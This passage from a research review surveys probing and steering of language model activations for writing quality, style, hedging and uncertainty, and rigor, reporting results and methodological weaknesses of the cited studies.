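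With Qwen3-8B, the average QWK over the eight assignments was 0.654, compared with 0.597 for KAES, the best earlier scoring system. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, also beat KAES, with 0.622. The advantage over KAES was smaller for the overall mark (0.709 against 0.679) than for some of the traits. Results varied widely between assignments, from 0.521 to 0.718.

The comparison with KAES is unfair, as Chi and colleagues point out, because they picked the best head by its score on the test essays. Suppose every head had a true QWK of 0.60, and the measured values varied around it by chance with a standard deviation of 0.015. The best of 1,024 independent heads would then score about 0.65 by luck. Real heads differ in quality and make similar mistakes, so the actual inflation is hard to estimate. Picking the head by its score on one of the training assignments would have avoided the problem.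 But chance variation of this size could not raise a useless probe's QWK from 0 to 0.65, so the activations do carry information about the marks.

The researchers also trained small neural networks with one hidden layer of 256 units on the same activations. These nonlinear probes did worse than the linear ones for all three models, with the average for Qwen3-8B falling from 0.654 to 0.554. Chi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model encodes writing quality linearly, at least to some degree.

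Overfitting is another possible explanation, since the network can closely approximate a linear probe if training goes well. The two probes scored almost the same on the overall mark (0.709 for the linear probe and 0.689 for the network), which every essay has. The network did much worse on organisation (0.590 and 0.296) and conventions (0.542 and 0.325), which are marked for at most half the assignments. This suggests that the network needed more varied training data. The comparison does show that a linear probe is the better practical choice here, which is relevant to rigor because labelled examples of it would also be scarce.

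A probe that works on essays from a new assignment may still fail on essays from another collection. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language proficiency did not generalize across collections.

### Quality judged on request and quality registered unasked

The instruction to evaluate the essay makes these results harder to interpret. Someone reading an essay for its content may barely notice how well it is organised unless asked to judge it. Similarly, a language model might assess the essay's quality only because the prompt tells it to. The probe would then recover that assessment, including any mistakes and biases.

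Chi and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b with parts of the input missing. The table gives the QWK for each version.

| Input to the model | Average over assignments | Overall mark | Organisation | Adherence to the assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment, essay and instruction | 0.652 | 0.698 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| Essay and instruction | 0.576 | 0.653 | 0.436 | 0.619 |
| Assignment and essay | 0.541 | 0.583 | 0.441 | 0.584 |
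| Essay only | 0.527 | 0.579 | 0.412 | 0.560 |

Removing the instruction lowered the average more than removing the assignment. Including the assignment raised the average by 0.076 when the model was also instructed to evaluate the essay, but by only 0.014 when it wasn't. This is consistent with the model comparing the essay with the assignment mainly when it has to evaluate the essay.

The position of the last token may account for part of the drop. With the instruction, the last token comes after a request for an assessment, so the model may combine information about the essay's quality there. Without the instruction, the last token is the end of the essay, and its activations may summarize a long text poorly. The researchers did not try averaging over all the tokens instead.

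The essay-only score of 0.527 is the most relevant to whether a model registers quality without being asked to assess it. The score is well above chance, so the activations contained information that predicts marks, but that information could be quite superficial. PAES, a 2020 system that relies partly on hand-designed text features, scored 0.543 on the same task, and most such features are simple statistics about words and sentences. A probe trained on essay length and spelling errors would have been an informative comparison.

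A researcher could ask a model how rigorous a paper is and train a probe on the activations that follow. If the model can't detect a flawed control group, the probe probably can't either, and if the model rates papers higher for using statistical vocabulary, the probe may too. Such a probe could be useful for reviewing papers, but its success would not show that the model represents rigor during ordinary reading. To test that, the researcher would have to give the model the paper without the question. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* uses this design for grammar, with bare sentences and models that haven't been trained to follow instructions.

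### Separate criteria or one overall impression

The probe for adherence to the assignment scored 0.619 in the table even when the model had not seen the assignment. The model could partly infer the assignment from the essay, but the probe may also have relied on general quality, since good essays tend to get high marks for every trait. Consistent with a shared sense of quality, the directions for different traits had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 for five of the eight assignments in all three models compared.

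Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined this problem more directly in *Inside the Scorer*. They used 75 responses from an English test for Taiwanese college students and 25 models that had up to 10 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. They put each response in a grading prompt, ran each model on it, and recorded the activation at the point where the model would write its grade.

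Ridge probes predicted the human grades better for longer texts. The average $R^2$ across models was 0.77 for essays of about 214 words, 0.63 for emails of about 117 words and 0.43 for short answers of about 47 words. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average grade. These figures are probably too high, because they come from the best layer and each task had only 21 to 30 responses. To check whether the results could be due to chance, Huang and colleagues retrained the probes on shuffled grades. After a correction for the number of layers, probes trained on the real grades did better than those trained on shuffled grades in all 25 models for essays, but in only nine for short answers.

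To find a direction for each criterion, the researchers had a language model worsen 26 good responses in one way at a time. "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give" in the version with bad grammar, and "Three tuors will be given" in the version with bad spelling. Two trained human graders checked all 104 damaged texts and named the intended fault every time. Each direction was the difference in average activation between the good and damaged versions.

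In the two longer tasks, these directions were partly separate. After a correction for noise, the directions for grammar and vocabulary had a cosine similarity of 0.49, while those for grammar and the relevance of the argument had a similarity of −0.10. From these results alone, one could reasonably conclude that the models evaluate each criterion separately.

Steering, however, gave little evidence that the directions work independently. If they did, adding the grammar direction should raise the grade of an essay with bad grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction does. Huang and colleagues measured the effect on the model's expected grade, which is the average of the possible grades weighted by the probability the model gives each. On average, the matching direction's effect was larger than a mismatched direction's by only 0.0074 of a grade, or less than 2% of the matching direction's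 effect. The difference was equally small in the seven models whose grades agreed best with people's.

The spelling and punctuation direction had the strongest effect on the grade. The direction for the relevance of the argument, the criterion closest to rigor, had no detectable effect. These models may therefore represent something about the argument without using it when they grade. However, the relevance direction came from only 12 pairs of essays, and the researchers steered one layer at a time, so they could have missed an effect.

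The pattern resembles the halo effect in human marking, where an examiner's overall impression influences the marks for individual criteria. Huang and colleagues could not tell whether the models merge criteria that people keep separate or reproduce how people mark, because their human grades covered only overall quality. Either way, a probe that predicts ratings of rigor could be measuring general polish. A good test would be whether the probe gives low scores to well-written reports of unsound experiments.

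### Choosing the better of two texts

A different approach is to train the probe on the model's reaction to a stated verdict. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, show the model two texts and a question, such as which summary is more coherent. They then add a sentence that gives the answer as "Choice 1", and in a second copy of the prompt the same sentence ends in "Choice 2". Everything else is identical, so the texts' topic and length affect both activations and largely cancel when the researchers subtract one from the other. The digits themselves also differ, so they first subtract the average activation for each digit:

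$$p(\text{first text is better}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot [(h_1 - \mu_1) - (h_2 - \mu_2)]\big).$$

$h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations at the two final digits, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their averages over all the examples. One version of the probe learns $w$ from human preferences by logistic regression. Another uses no labels and takes the first principal component of the differences as $w$, assuming that the model's agreement or disagreement with the stated answer is the largest source of variation.

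The researchers tested models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 123 billion parameters. Three of their datasets contain human ratings of text quality. NEWSROOM and SummEval contain news summaries rated for qualities such as coherence and relevance, and HANNA contains short stories rated for qualities such as empathy and surprise. Three more datasets test common sense, for example by asking which ending fits a story.

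The probes trained without labels agreed with people better than the models' own answers did in all but one case, the smallest Qwen model, even though the models answered each question twice, with the texts in both orders, to correct for any preference for the first or second position. Within a model family, a probe on a small model nearly always did better than asking a much larger one. Training the probes with labels improved the results further, and for the Gemma models a probe trained on 5,000 examples also did better than retraining the whole model on the same examples. On a separate set of chatbot answers, where human judges agreed with one another 80% of the time, both kinds of probe reached F1 scores of about 0.8.

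Maiya and colleagues used only models trained to follow instructions and human preferences. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that models without that later training already contain information about preferences.

The most revealing test was to train a probe on one dataset and apply it to another. The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3.1 70B on the two sets of summaries.

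| Training data | Tested on NEWSROOM, with labels | Tested on NEWSROOM, without labels | Tested on SummEval, with labels | Tested on SummEval, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other set of summaries | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Short stories (HANNA) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Story endings (ROCStories) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The probes trained without labels scored the same whatever their training data was. A labelled probe trained on story endings even judged summaries better than one trained on other summaries. Learning which ending makes sense is unlikely to produce a direction for coherence, so the probes seem to have found a general direction for whether the model accepts the stated answer, with the question in the prompt determining what that answer is about. Maiya and colleagues similarly describe it as a feature of belief or judgement that doesn't depend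 on the task.

The probes also held up fairly well on questions written to mislead. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows the instructions, the researchers trained probes on ordinary examples and tested them on adversarial ones. Performance dropped for both probes and direct answers, but it dropped much less for the probes in all but one group of adversarial examples.

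Removing the direction barely affected the models' own judgements, changing the F1 score by at most 0.03 in the five models Maiya and colleagues tested. They suggest that a model may have several directions that work equally well, or that the probe detects the model's assessment of an answer already written, while the model uses other features to choose the answer.

An editor could easily adapt this method to rigor by changing the question to which of two papers is more rigorous, and wouldn't need any labelled papers. But the probe would still measure the model's judgment when asked about rigor, and it would compare papers instead of scoring each one.

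### Formality and other styles

Researchers probing for style more often do so without asking the model to assess the text. Du and colleagues had already found that tone can vary independently of sentiment. Probes for individual styles can be very accurate. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), a logistic probe on a small Japanese-English model detected honorific register, the polite forms of Japanese, with 95.9% accuracy (averaged over the two classes so that the larger one does not dominate). A difference-of-means probe reached 94.7%, and a random direction 64.1%. The same study warns against trusting such numbers alone, because its probe for indirect refusals scored 95.3% but tests of the model's behaviour showed that figure to be misleading.

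The layer at which a probe succeeds can suggest which features of the text it uses. *It's How You Ask* (2026) describes a probe that separates two ways of writing, one associated with women and one with men, with 98.8% accuracy in a 28-layer version of Llama. Accuracy peaked at layer 5, before the model had done most of its processing, so individual words and phrases may have been enough. They may also be enough for a graded quality such as intensity. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a ridge probe ranked 529 passages by intensity almost equally well at every layer. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the intensity ratings, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the ratings.

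Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, compared Gemma-2-9B's activations at words that have both a standard and a slang meaning, using sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian. "Sick", for example, can describe an ill person or an impressive car. Keeping the word the same across both meanings ruled out the simplest shortcut, which is to identify slang from the word alone.

They used a sparse autoencoder rather than a linear probe. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary, which here had 131,072. They ranked the features by how much more often each was active for slang than for standard uses. At layer 20, ten features were among the top 100 in all three languages. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was seven.

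None of the features was a good detector alone. One was right 97% of the time when it was active, but it was active for only 24% of the slang. Informality in this model is therefore more spread out than sentiment was in the review network, where one unit carried nearly all the information about sentiment.

Kialy and colleagues then averaged the directions of the ten features and added the result to the model's activations as the model wrote. Going from the strongest formal setting to the strongest informal one lowered the average formality score from 0.55 to 0.25 in six languages not used to find the features, including Japanese and Georgian. This is the best recent evidence that a model represents formality as more than a set of words. However, a language model gave the formality scores, which correlated at only 0.62 with human ratings. Slang and standard uses of a word also differ in meaning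 and emotion (calling a car "sick" is praise), so the features may represent more than informality.

### Finding styles without naming them

In all of these studies, the researchers chose a style in advance. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, instead looked for styles in the variation among a model's own answers. They had a model answer the same prompt 30 times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ, and averaged the activations over each answer. They then used PCA to find the two directions along which the 30 averages varied most. Finally, they steered the model both ways along each direction and had another language model describe the difference between the resulting texts in one word, such as "formality" or "sarcasm".

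To test whether these directions meant anything to people, eight annotators were asked which features of style they would like to control for each of 20 prompts. They made 245 different requests. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the directions matched a request. The directions covered 43.6% of what each annotator wanted for a prompt. The most they could have covered was 51.7%, because the method finds only two directions per prompt and annotators wanted 3.9 on average. The matching was fairly lenient and would count "snarkiness" as a match for "sarcasm". In a second check, human raters judged that the steered texts fitted their labels in 75.6% of ratings.

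The results depended heavily on the model. Only 35.3% of the directions from DeepSeek-7B-Chat matched a request, because its answers varied mainly in structure and format. Mallavarapu and Gu got a slightly higher rate, 38.4%, without the models' activations, by applying PCA to text embeddings from a separate encoder. The directions from the encoder mostly tracked length and shared vocabulary. The main experiment did not control for length or format, so some of its matching directions may also partly reflect them.

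*Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (Kim and Jurgens, 2026) recovers a much wider range of named styles. However, it uses a model with extra training to recognise authors, so the result isn't evidence about language models without that training.

The sampling method could find speculativeness only for prompts whose answers vary a lot in how speculative they are. Thirty answers about life on other planets might differ mainly in how far they go beyond the evidence, unlike thirty answers about the boiling point of water.

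## Speculativeness as hedged wording and as actual uncertainty

A text can seem speculative because its author hedges, because the model processing it doesn't know whether the claim is true, or because the claim has little support. The three often occur together, so a probe trained on speculative texts could be detecting any of them, but only lack of support matches the definition of speculativeness. Each can occur without the other two:

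- Hedged wording: "Water may perhaps boil at 100 °C at sea level." The claim is well supported, and any current language model knows it.
- Uncertainty in the model: "The parish register lists fourteen baptisms in 1743." The sentence has no hedge and the register settles the matter, but a model that has never processed the register can't know the number.
- Lack of support: "Copper bracelets cure arthritis." The sentence has no hedge, and a model can be confident that the claim is wrong.

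Researchers have found directions in a model's activations that are related to hedging and to the model's own uncertainty. The best-studied one predicts whether the model is about to hedge or decline to answer a question. Nobody appears to have tested whether it can measure the speculativeness of text that the model reads.

### Scoring the doubt in an answer

That direction comes from Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They define the verbal uncertainty of an answer by its effect on a listener:

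$$\mathrm{VU}(U \mid C) = 1 - \Pr(P \mid U, C).$$

$P$ is the claim, $U$ is the wording of the answer and $C$ is the question. Suppose someone asks for the 29th largest city in England, and the reply is "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". If this leaves the listener 60% sure that Bournemouth is right, the verbal uncertainty is 0.4. The plain reply "Bournemouth" would have a lower verbal uncertainty.

To score thousands of answers, Ji and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rate each answer's decisiveness from 0 to 1. Verbal uncertainty is 1 minus that rating. The instructions included four example answers to a question about a television series. An answer with "I think" gets 0.8, and one with three hedges gets 0.6. An answer that names two possible episodes gets 0.5 even though it has no hedge words, so the rating depends on more than vocabulary. "I don't know" gets 0, so declining to answer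 counts as maximally uncertain.

The rating method comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024). They checked it by inserting expressions such as "highly likely" into 100 answers. The judge model's average rating for each expression generally agreed with the probabilities that people had given in a survey.

A judge model can agree with people on average and still differ from many individuals, because people vary substantially in how much doubt they take a hedge to convey, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out. A model's own knowledge can also distort its ratings. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked ten models what probability a speaker's words implied. Seven interpreted the expressions much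 as people do, but the models' answers differed systematically depending on whether the speaker's statement was true. A judge model might therefore rate "probably Paris" and "probably Lyon" differently as answers to a question about the French capital, although both express the same doubt.

### From questions to a direction

Ji and colleagues used three sets of factual questions: TriviaQA, written by trivia enthusiasts; NQ-Open, taken from Google searches; and PopQA, which covers many obscure people and things. They tested three small models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered every question several times, with an instruction to hedge if it was unsure. A question's verbal uncertainty was the average score of its answers.

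They then computed a difference-of-means direction from the questions with the highest and lowest scores, using the activation at each question's last token.

From the middle layers onward, the directions from the three question sets had high cosine similarity with one another. In all three models, adding the direction to every token made the answers more uncertain, and subtracting it made them more decisive. A direction computed from TriviaQA also worked on the other two sets.

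In one example, the effect grew with the strength of steering. Without steering, the model correctly named the Harlem River when asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East River. With weak steering, it still named the river but said it was uncertain, and with stronger steering, it said it couldn't verify the name.

Because one judge model both selected the training questions and scored the steered answers, the agreement could be circular. As a partial check, the researchers found a second direction without the judge, using each answer's similarity to stock phrases such as "I simply don't know". Steering with that direction had the same effect.

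For their main intervention, Ji and colleagues counted a question as uncertain only if its score was at least 0.9, and as certain only if it was at most 0.05. In the judge's examples, an answer with three hedges has a verbal uncertainty of 0.4, so a question could reach 0.9 only if the model declined to answer it nearly every time. The direction may therefore mostly separate questions the model declines from questions it answers plainly. The hedged answers that most resemble speculative writing had little or no part in computing it.

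### Measuring uncertainty from repeated answers

To find out whether a model hedges when it is actually unsure, researchers need a measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend on hedging. Ji and colleagues used semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe the procedure. The model answers the question about ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

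$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

The result is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and ln 10 = 2.30 when ten answers all differ. Ji and colleagues give an example in between. Asked when McDonald's had sold a million burgers, Llama gave a date in 1954 or 1955 three times and said four times that it didn't know. The other three answers each formed a group of their own. The semantic entropy is

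$$-(0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.4\ln 0.4 + 3 \times 0.1\ln 0.1) = 1.42.$$

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. An entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer averaged 0.691. A logistic probe trained to predict correctness from the model's activations reached 0.687, and its performance fell when the test questions came from a different dataset.

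Semantic entropy measures consistency rather than knowledge, so it can be too low. When Ji and colleagues asked a model what a third divided by a half is, it kept answering 6 instead of two thirds, and its semantic entropy was 0. It was also 0 when the model declined ten times to say which television creatures ate blue string pudding. Semantic entropy can also be too high. It was 1.83 for a question about the winner of the 2013 Grand National, although the answers that Ji and colleagues list all name the right horse and differ on the jockey and the finishing time.

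A probe can estimate semantic entropy without sampling repeated answers. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) reports that both linear and nonlinear probes recovered a label derived from semantic entropy, and that they performed better in later layers. A model's activations therefore contain information about its uncertainty as well as about whether it will hedge.

### How closely hedging follows uncertainty

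Ji and colleagues found only a loose connection between hedged wording and actual uncertainty. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA.

The way Ji and colleagues measured verbal and semantic uncertainty probably explains part of the very low figure for PopQA. Llama consistently declined to answer 31% of the PopQA questions, compared with 1.4% for TriviaQA and 3.2% for NQ-Open. A question that the model always declines has the highest possible verbal uncertainty and a semantic entropy of 0, so it counts as a mismatch even though the refusal correctly signals that the model lacks the answer. Ji and colleagues were concerned with the opposite mismatch, in which a model's answers vary in meaning but each sounds certain.

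Yona and colleagues found a mismatch between hedged wording and actual uncertainty in GPT and Gemini models. The models never hedged unless instructed to express doubt, even when their repeated answers contradicted one another. With the instruction, they sometimes hedged, but their hedging was only weakly related to how consistent their answers were.

To match the wording to the uncertainty, Ji and colleagues first predicted which questions were likely to get hallucinated answers, meaning false statements presented as fact. For those questions, they rescaled semantic entropy to between 0 and 1, subtracted verbal uncertainty, and used the difference as the steering strength. For example, a rescaled entropy of 0.9 and a verbal uncertainty of 0.1 give a strength of 0.8. If the model already hedges enough, the strength is 0. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

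| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation before and after | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.38 → 0.69 | 0.05 → 0.34 |
| Confident wrong answers | 23.3% → 19.0% | 40.2% → 26.2% | 33.7% → 21.6% |
| Questions declined | 5.4% → 8.2% | 9.1% → 19.6% | 42.8% → 55.8% |
| Correct answers | 71.3% → 70.6% | 50.7% → 47.7% | 23.5% → 21.0% |

Across four models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the rate of confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average from its original level, although the models did not become more knowledgeable. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average fall was 10.1 percentage points, but only 3.4 points came from the model hedging answers that were still wrong. The other 6.7 came mainly from the model declining more questions, including some it would have answered correctly.

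Random vectors of similar size produced part of the same effect. On TriviaQA, they reduced confident wrong answers by 3.2 points, compared with 4.3 for the uncertainty direction. On the other two datasets, the uncertainty direction reduced them by 14.0 and 12.1 points, compared with 5.0 and 4.9 for the random vectors. The uncertainty direction clearly has a specific effect, but a little over 40% of its total reduction may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

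*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found a similar separation inside models between accuracy and stated numerical confidence. It used one ridge probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence the model would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence on new questions. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Steering along a difference-of-means direction for stated confidence changed the confidence that models reported. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering and ranged from 18% to 86% with it.

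The near-zero similarity is hard to interpret because the two probes used activations from different prompts, one asking for an answer and the other for a confidence rating. Miao and Ungar also compared difference-of-means directions within a single prompt. The similarity reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for both an answer and a confidence rating. The relationship between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy therefore depends on what the prompt asks for, and a probe trained under one prompt may not work under another.

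### What a direction from questions can predict

Like Seto's probe, Ji and colleagues' direction uses activations from before the model has written anything. It therefore predicts whether the model will express doubt, whereas an editor looking for speculative passages needs to know how far a finished text goes beyond its evidence.

The model's own uncertainty would be a poor measure of a text's speculativeness. A probe that detected it perfectly would flag the sentence about the parish register but not the one about copper bracelets. It would also give different results for different models, since a model with more medical knowledge would be uncertain about fewer medical claims. The direction for the model's uncertainty might still respond to hedges or weak evidence in a finished text. To test this, a researcher would only need to score existing texts along that direction and compare the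 scores with readers' judgements.

A probe applied to questions can also succeed by detecting how hard they are. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined probes that predict, early in a model's reasoning, whether its answer will be correct. Activations added little to predictions across different questions once difficulty was taken into account, though they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Ji and colleagues' direction could similarly reflect how obscure a question's subject is. A probe for speculativeness could detect topics that people often speculate about, such as life on other planets.

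The training questions also have to include some that the model can't answer. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe for uncertainty will fail if the model has memorised the training questions or finds them all easy. Stronger models therefore need harder questions, and a direction found with trivia may be hard to reproduce in a model that knows nearly all the answers.

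### Uncertainty that comes from the evidence

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which the evidence in the text determines whether the model should be uncertain. This is closer to the definition of speculativeness. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out the red and white boxes, the pencil is in the blue one, but if it rules out only the white box, the pencil might be in the blue one. Outside knowledge doesn't help, so "might" is right only because the evidence is incomplete.

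The model was often too confident. In stories that left the question open, it expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words and 27% of the time when it could say "I don't know". When it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave the top rating in 80% of these stories.

To find what produces the hedges, Mazzaccara and colleagues used a transcoder, a second network that approximates part of the model's computation with a dictionary of features, similar to the sparse autoencoder that Kialy and colleagues used for slang. They picked 20 features that were more active when the evidence left the question open and that pushed the model towards "might" or "could". Suppressing these features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%. Multiplying their activity by 2.5 or more corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers. Changing random features had no such effect, and neither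 did suppressing the 20 features most associated with certainty. The researchers conclude that this model makes assertions by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides that default.

Tripling the same features' activity also turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into "I don't know", although the researchers had selected the features for their effect on "might" and "could". Hedging and declining to answer therefore share some causes in this model. That supports Ji and colleagues' decision to put both on one scale, even if their uncertain group consisted mostly of declined questions. The features corrected only one of 241 numerical ratings.

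These results make it more plausible that a model could detect unsupported claims, since changing one premise was enough to change the answer. But the open stories rule out fewer boxes than the settled ones, so features that only tracked the number of exclusions could have passed the selection. The researchers also measured the features as the model prepared its own answer, not as it read someone else's claim. A closer test of speculativeness would add another person's conclusion, such as "so the pencil is in the blue box", to both versions of the story. The wording would be the same, but the conclusion would go beyond the evidence only in the open version. If a probe on the conclusion's last token could tell the versions apart, it would be detecting something other than hedges.

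### Changing the certainty of the input

In *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025) varied the certainty of the text a model reads, using 3,114 pairs of inputs. They describe the texts as clinical, but they built the pairs from a collection of persuasive claims about matters such as online privacy and social media. In each claim, they replaced a word like "must" or "should" with a blank and offered two options, such as "A) must B) might". One input in each pair ends with the letter A and the other with B.

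They recorded the activation at the final letter and defined the model's sensitivity to uncertainty at layer $\ell$ as the average distance between the two versions:

$$\mathrm{MSU}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert h_i^{(\ell,\,\text{certain})} - h_i^{(\ell,\,\text{uncertain})}\big\rVert.$$

In three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, the distance grew with depth. In Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from 2.67 at layer 0 to 31.96 at layer 15, the last layer. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that models encode linguistic uncertainty progressively, as a high-level feature.

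The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it lacks a control for the changed token. In Sridhar and colleagues' examples, A always stands for the stronger word and B for the weaker one. Activations for inputs that end in different letters will form separate clusters, whatever the options mean. A comparison with neutral options, such as "A) red B) blue", would have shown how much of the distance comes from the letters. Swapping A and B in half of the pairs would also have helped.

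The growth with depth may also occur because activations usually get larger in later layers, which increases the distances between them. If two texts have activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) at one layer and (10, 0) and (0, 10) at a later layer, the distance is ten times larger but the texts are no easier to tell apart. Dividing each distance by the typical size of activations at that layer would correct for this.

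Changing a word to make a sentence more speculative can also change more than its certainty. In "governments must do more to protect privacy", "must" expresses an obligation, so replacing it with "might" turns a demand into a statement about what could happen. A better pair would keep the type of claim the same, as in "the scan shows a fracture" and "the scan may show a fracture". Even a perfect experiment with such pairs would only show that a model detects hedges.

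### Hedges without doubt, and doubt without hedges

Early systems for detecting hedges matched text against lists of cue words such as "may" and "suggest". *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (2025) explains that such lists are not enough because the meaning of a cue varies with its context. For example, "may" in "Participants may withdraw at any time" gives permission rather than expressing doubt. Some later systems also look for phrases that cancel a cue, or for "if" clauses that express uncertainty without any of the listed words.

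Hedge detectors also tend to work best on the kind of text they were trained on. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) examined whether scientific writing about genetically modified organisms hedges less than news coverage does. Its classifier, trained on biomedical text, performed significantly worse on scientific abstracts and news articles about these organisms, especially the news articles. It also seemed biased towards labelling long sentences as hedged, since they are more likely to contain a cue. The results were too unreliable to answer the paper's question. A probe trained on hedged and unhedged biomedical sentences could have both problems, so its builder should test it on other kinds of writing and on sentences of equal length.

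More recent methods give a graded score. *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications* (2025) used a network trained on biomedical sentences with three levels of uncertainty, and averaged the levels, weighted by the probability the network gave each. If a sentence has probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for levels 1, 2 and 3, its score is 2.1. The study also had ChatGPT rate the certainty of sentences from 1 to 100. Scores like these could serve as labels for a linear probe, but the probe would learn how certain the authors sound, because that is what the scores measure.

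*Saying More Than They Know* tries to measure the gap between how a text sounds and how well the evidence supports it. It compares two sentences about sleep deprivation. One says that some studies suggest it may impair a particular kind of memory, and the other says that it "without question" destroys the brain's capacity to retain what it has learned. The first contains more hedges, but the second goes much further beyond the evidence.

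The study's measure of this gap rises when a text combines many rhetorical devices, such as lists of three, with vague references to complexity, and falls when the text uses wording that ties claims to evidence or limits their scope. Across 225 argumentative texts, the measure averaged 0.017 for language models, 0.012 for human non-experts and 0.009 for human experts. Language models left the question open at the end of 24% of their texts, compared with 8% for non-experts and 2.7% for experts.

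Experts used the most markers that the study counts as genuine, at 0.283 per sentence, compared with 0.242 for language models and 0.182 for non-experts. These markers include "might", "may" and "could". A probe that responded only to such words could therefore rate the experts' writing as the most speculative, even if the experts were only more careful to say how far their evidence went.

A language model annotated the study's texts without a full check against human annotators. The prompts for the machine-written texts also asked for honest engagement with uncertainty, which may have changed the amount of hedging. The categories depend on wording, so a text gets credit for saying "some studies suggest" whether or not such studies exist. To label a text as unsupported, someone has to compare its claims with the evidence.

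## Rigor as the language of sound method and as sound method itself

The closest published test of a probe for rigor suggests that such a probe could detect the vocabulary of careful research rather than the soundness of the research. In two language models, a probe could distinguish suitable methods from unsuitable ones even in a subject absent from its training, but a probe for impossible statistics could not generalize to a new subject. The test has weaknesses, and at least one surface cue that it did not rule out could explain the first probe's success.

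### One claim presented in six ways

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, wrote workplace conversations in which colleagues discuss a number and then ask an AI assistant for its best estimate. Four sources give figures: a senior colleague, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party such as a customer. The number is the share of customers a company keeps (venture capital), the return on an advertising campaign (marketing) or the prevalence of a disease (public health).

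The table describes the six versions of the analyst's message for a venture-capital estimate of 75%. The last column shows how often models picked the analyst as the most credible source when the other three disagreed with the analyst. The ranges cover six models (three Claude models, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1) and combine the three subjects.

| Version | What the analyst reports | Picked as most credible |
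|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | A model of customer losses gives about 75% | 7–36% |
| Sound method, no statistics | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for comparing several customer groups | 62–98% |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% | 78–100% |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 | 76–100% |
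| Unsuitable method, no statistics | Technical jargon that doesn't fit the task, with a sample of 2,400 | 16–64% |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same jargon, with an $R^2$ of 0.89 | 26–78% |

A short calculation shows why the narrow interval is impossible. For a share of 75% in a sample of 2,400, a 95% interval extends on each side by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.017.$$

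The interval should therefore run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of 3.5 percentage points. The analyst reports a width of 0.06 points, which would require about 8 million accounts.

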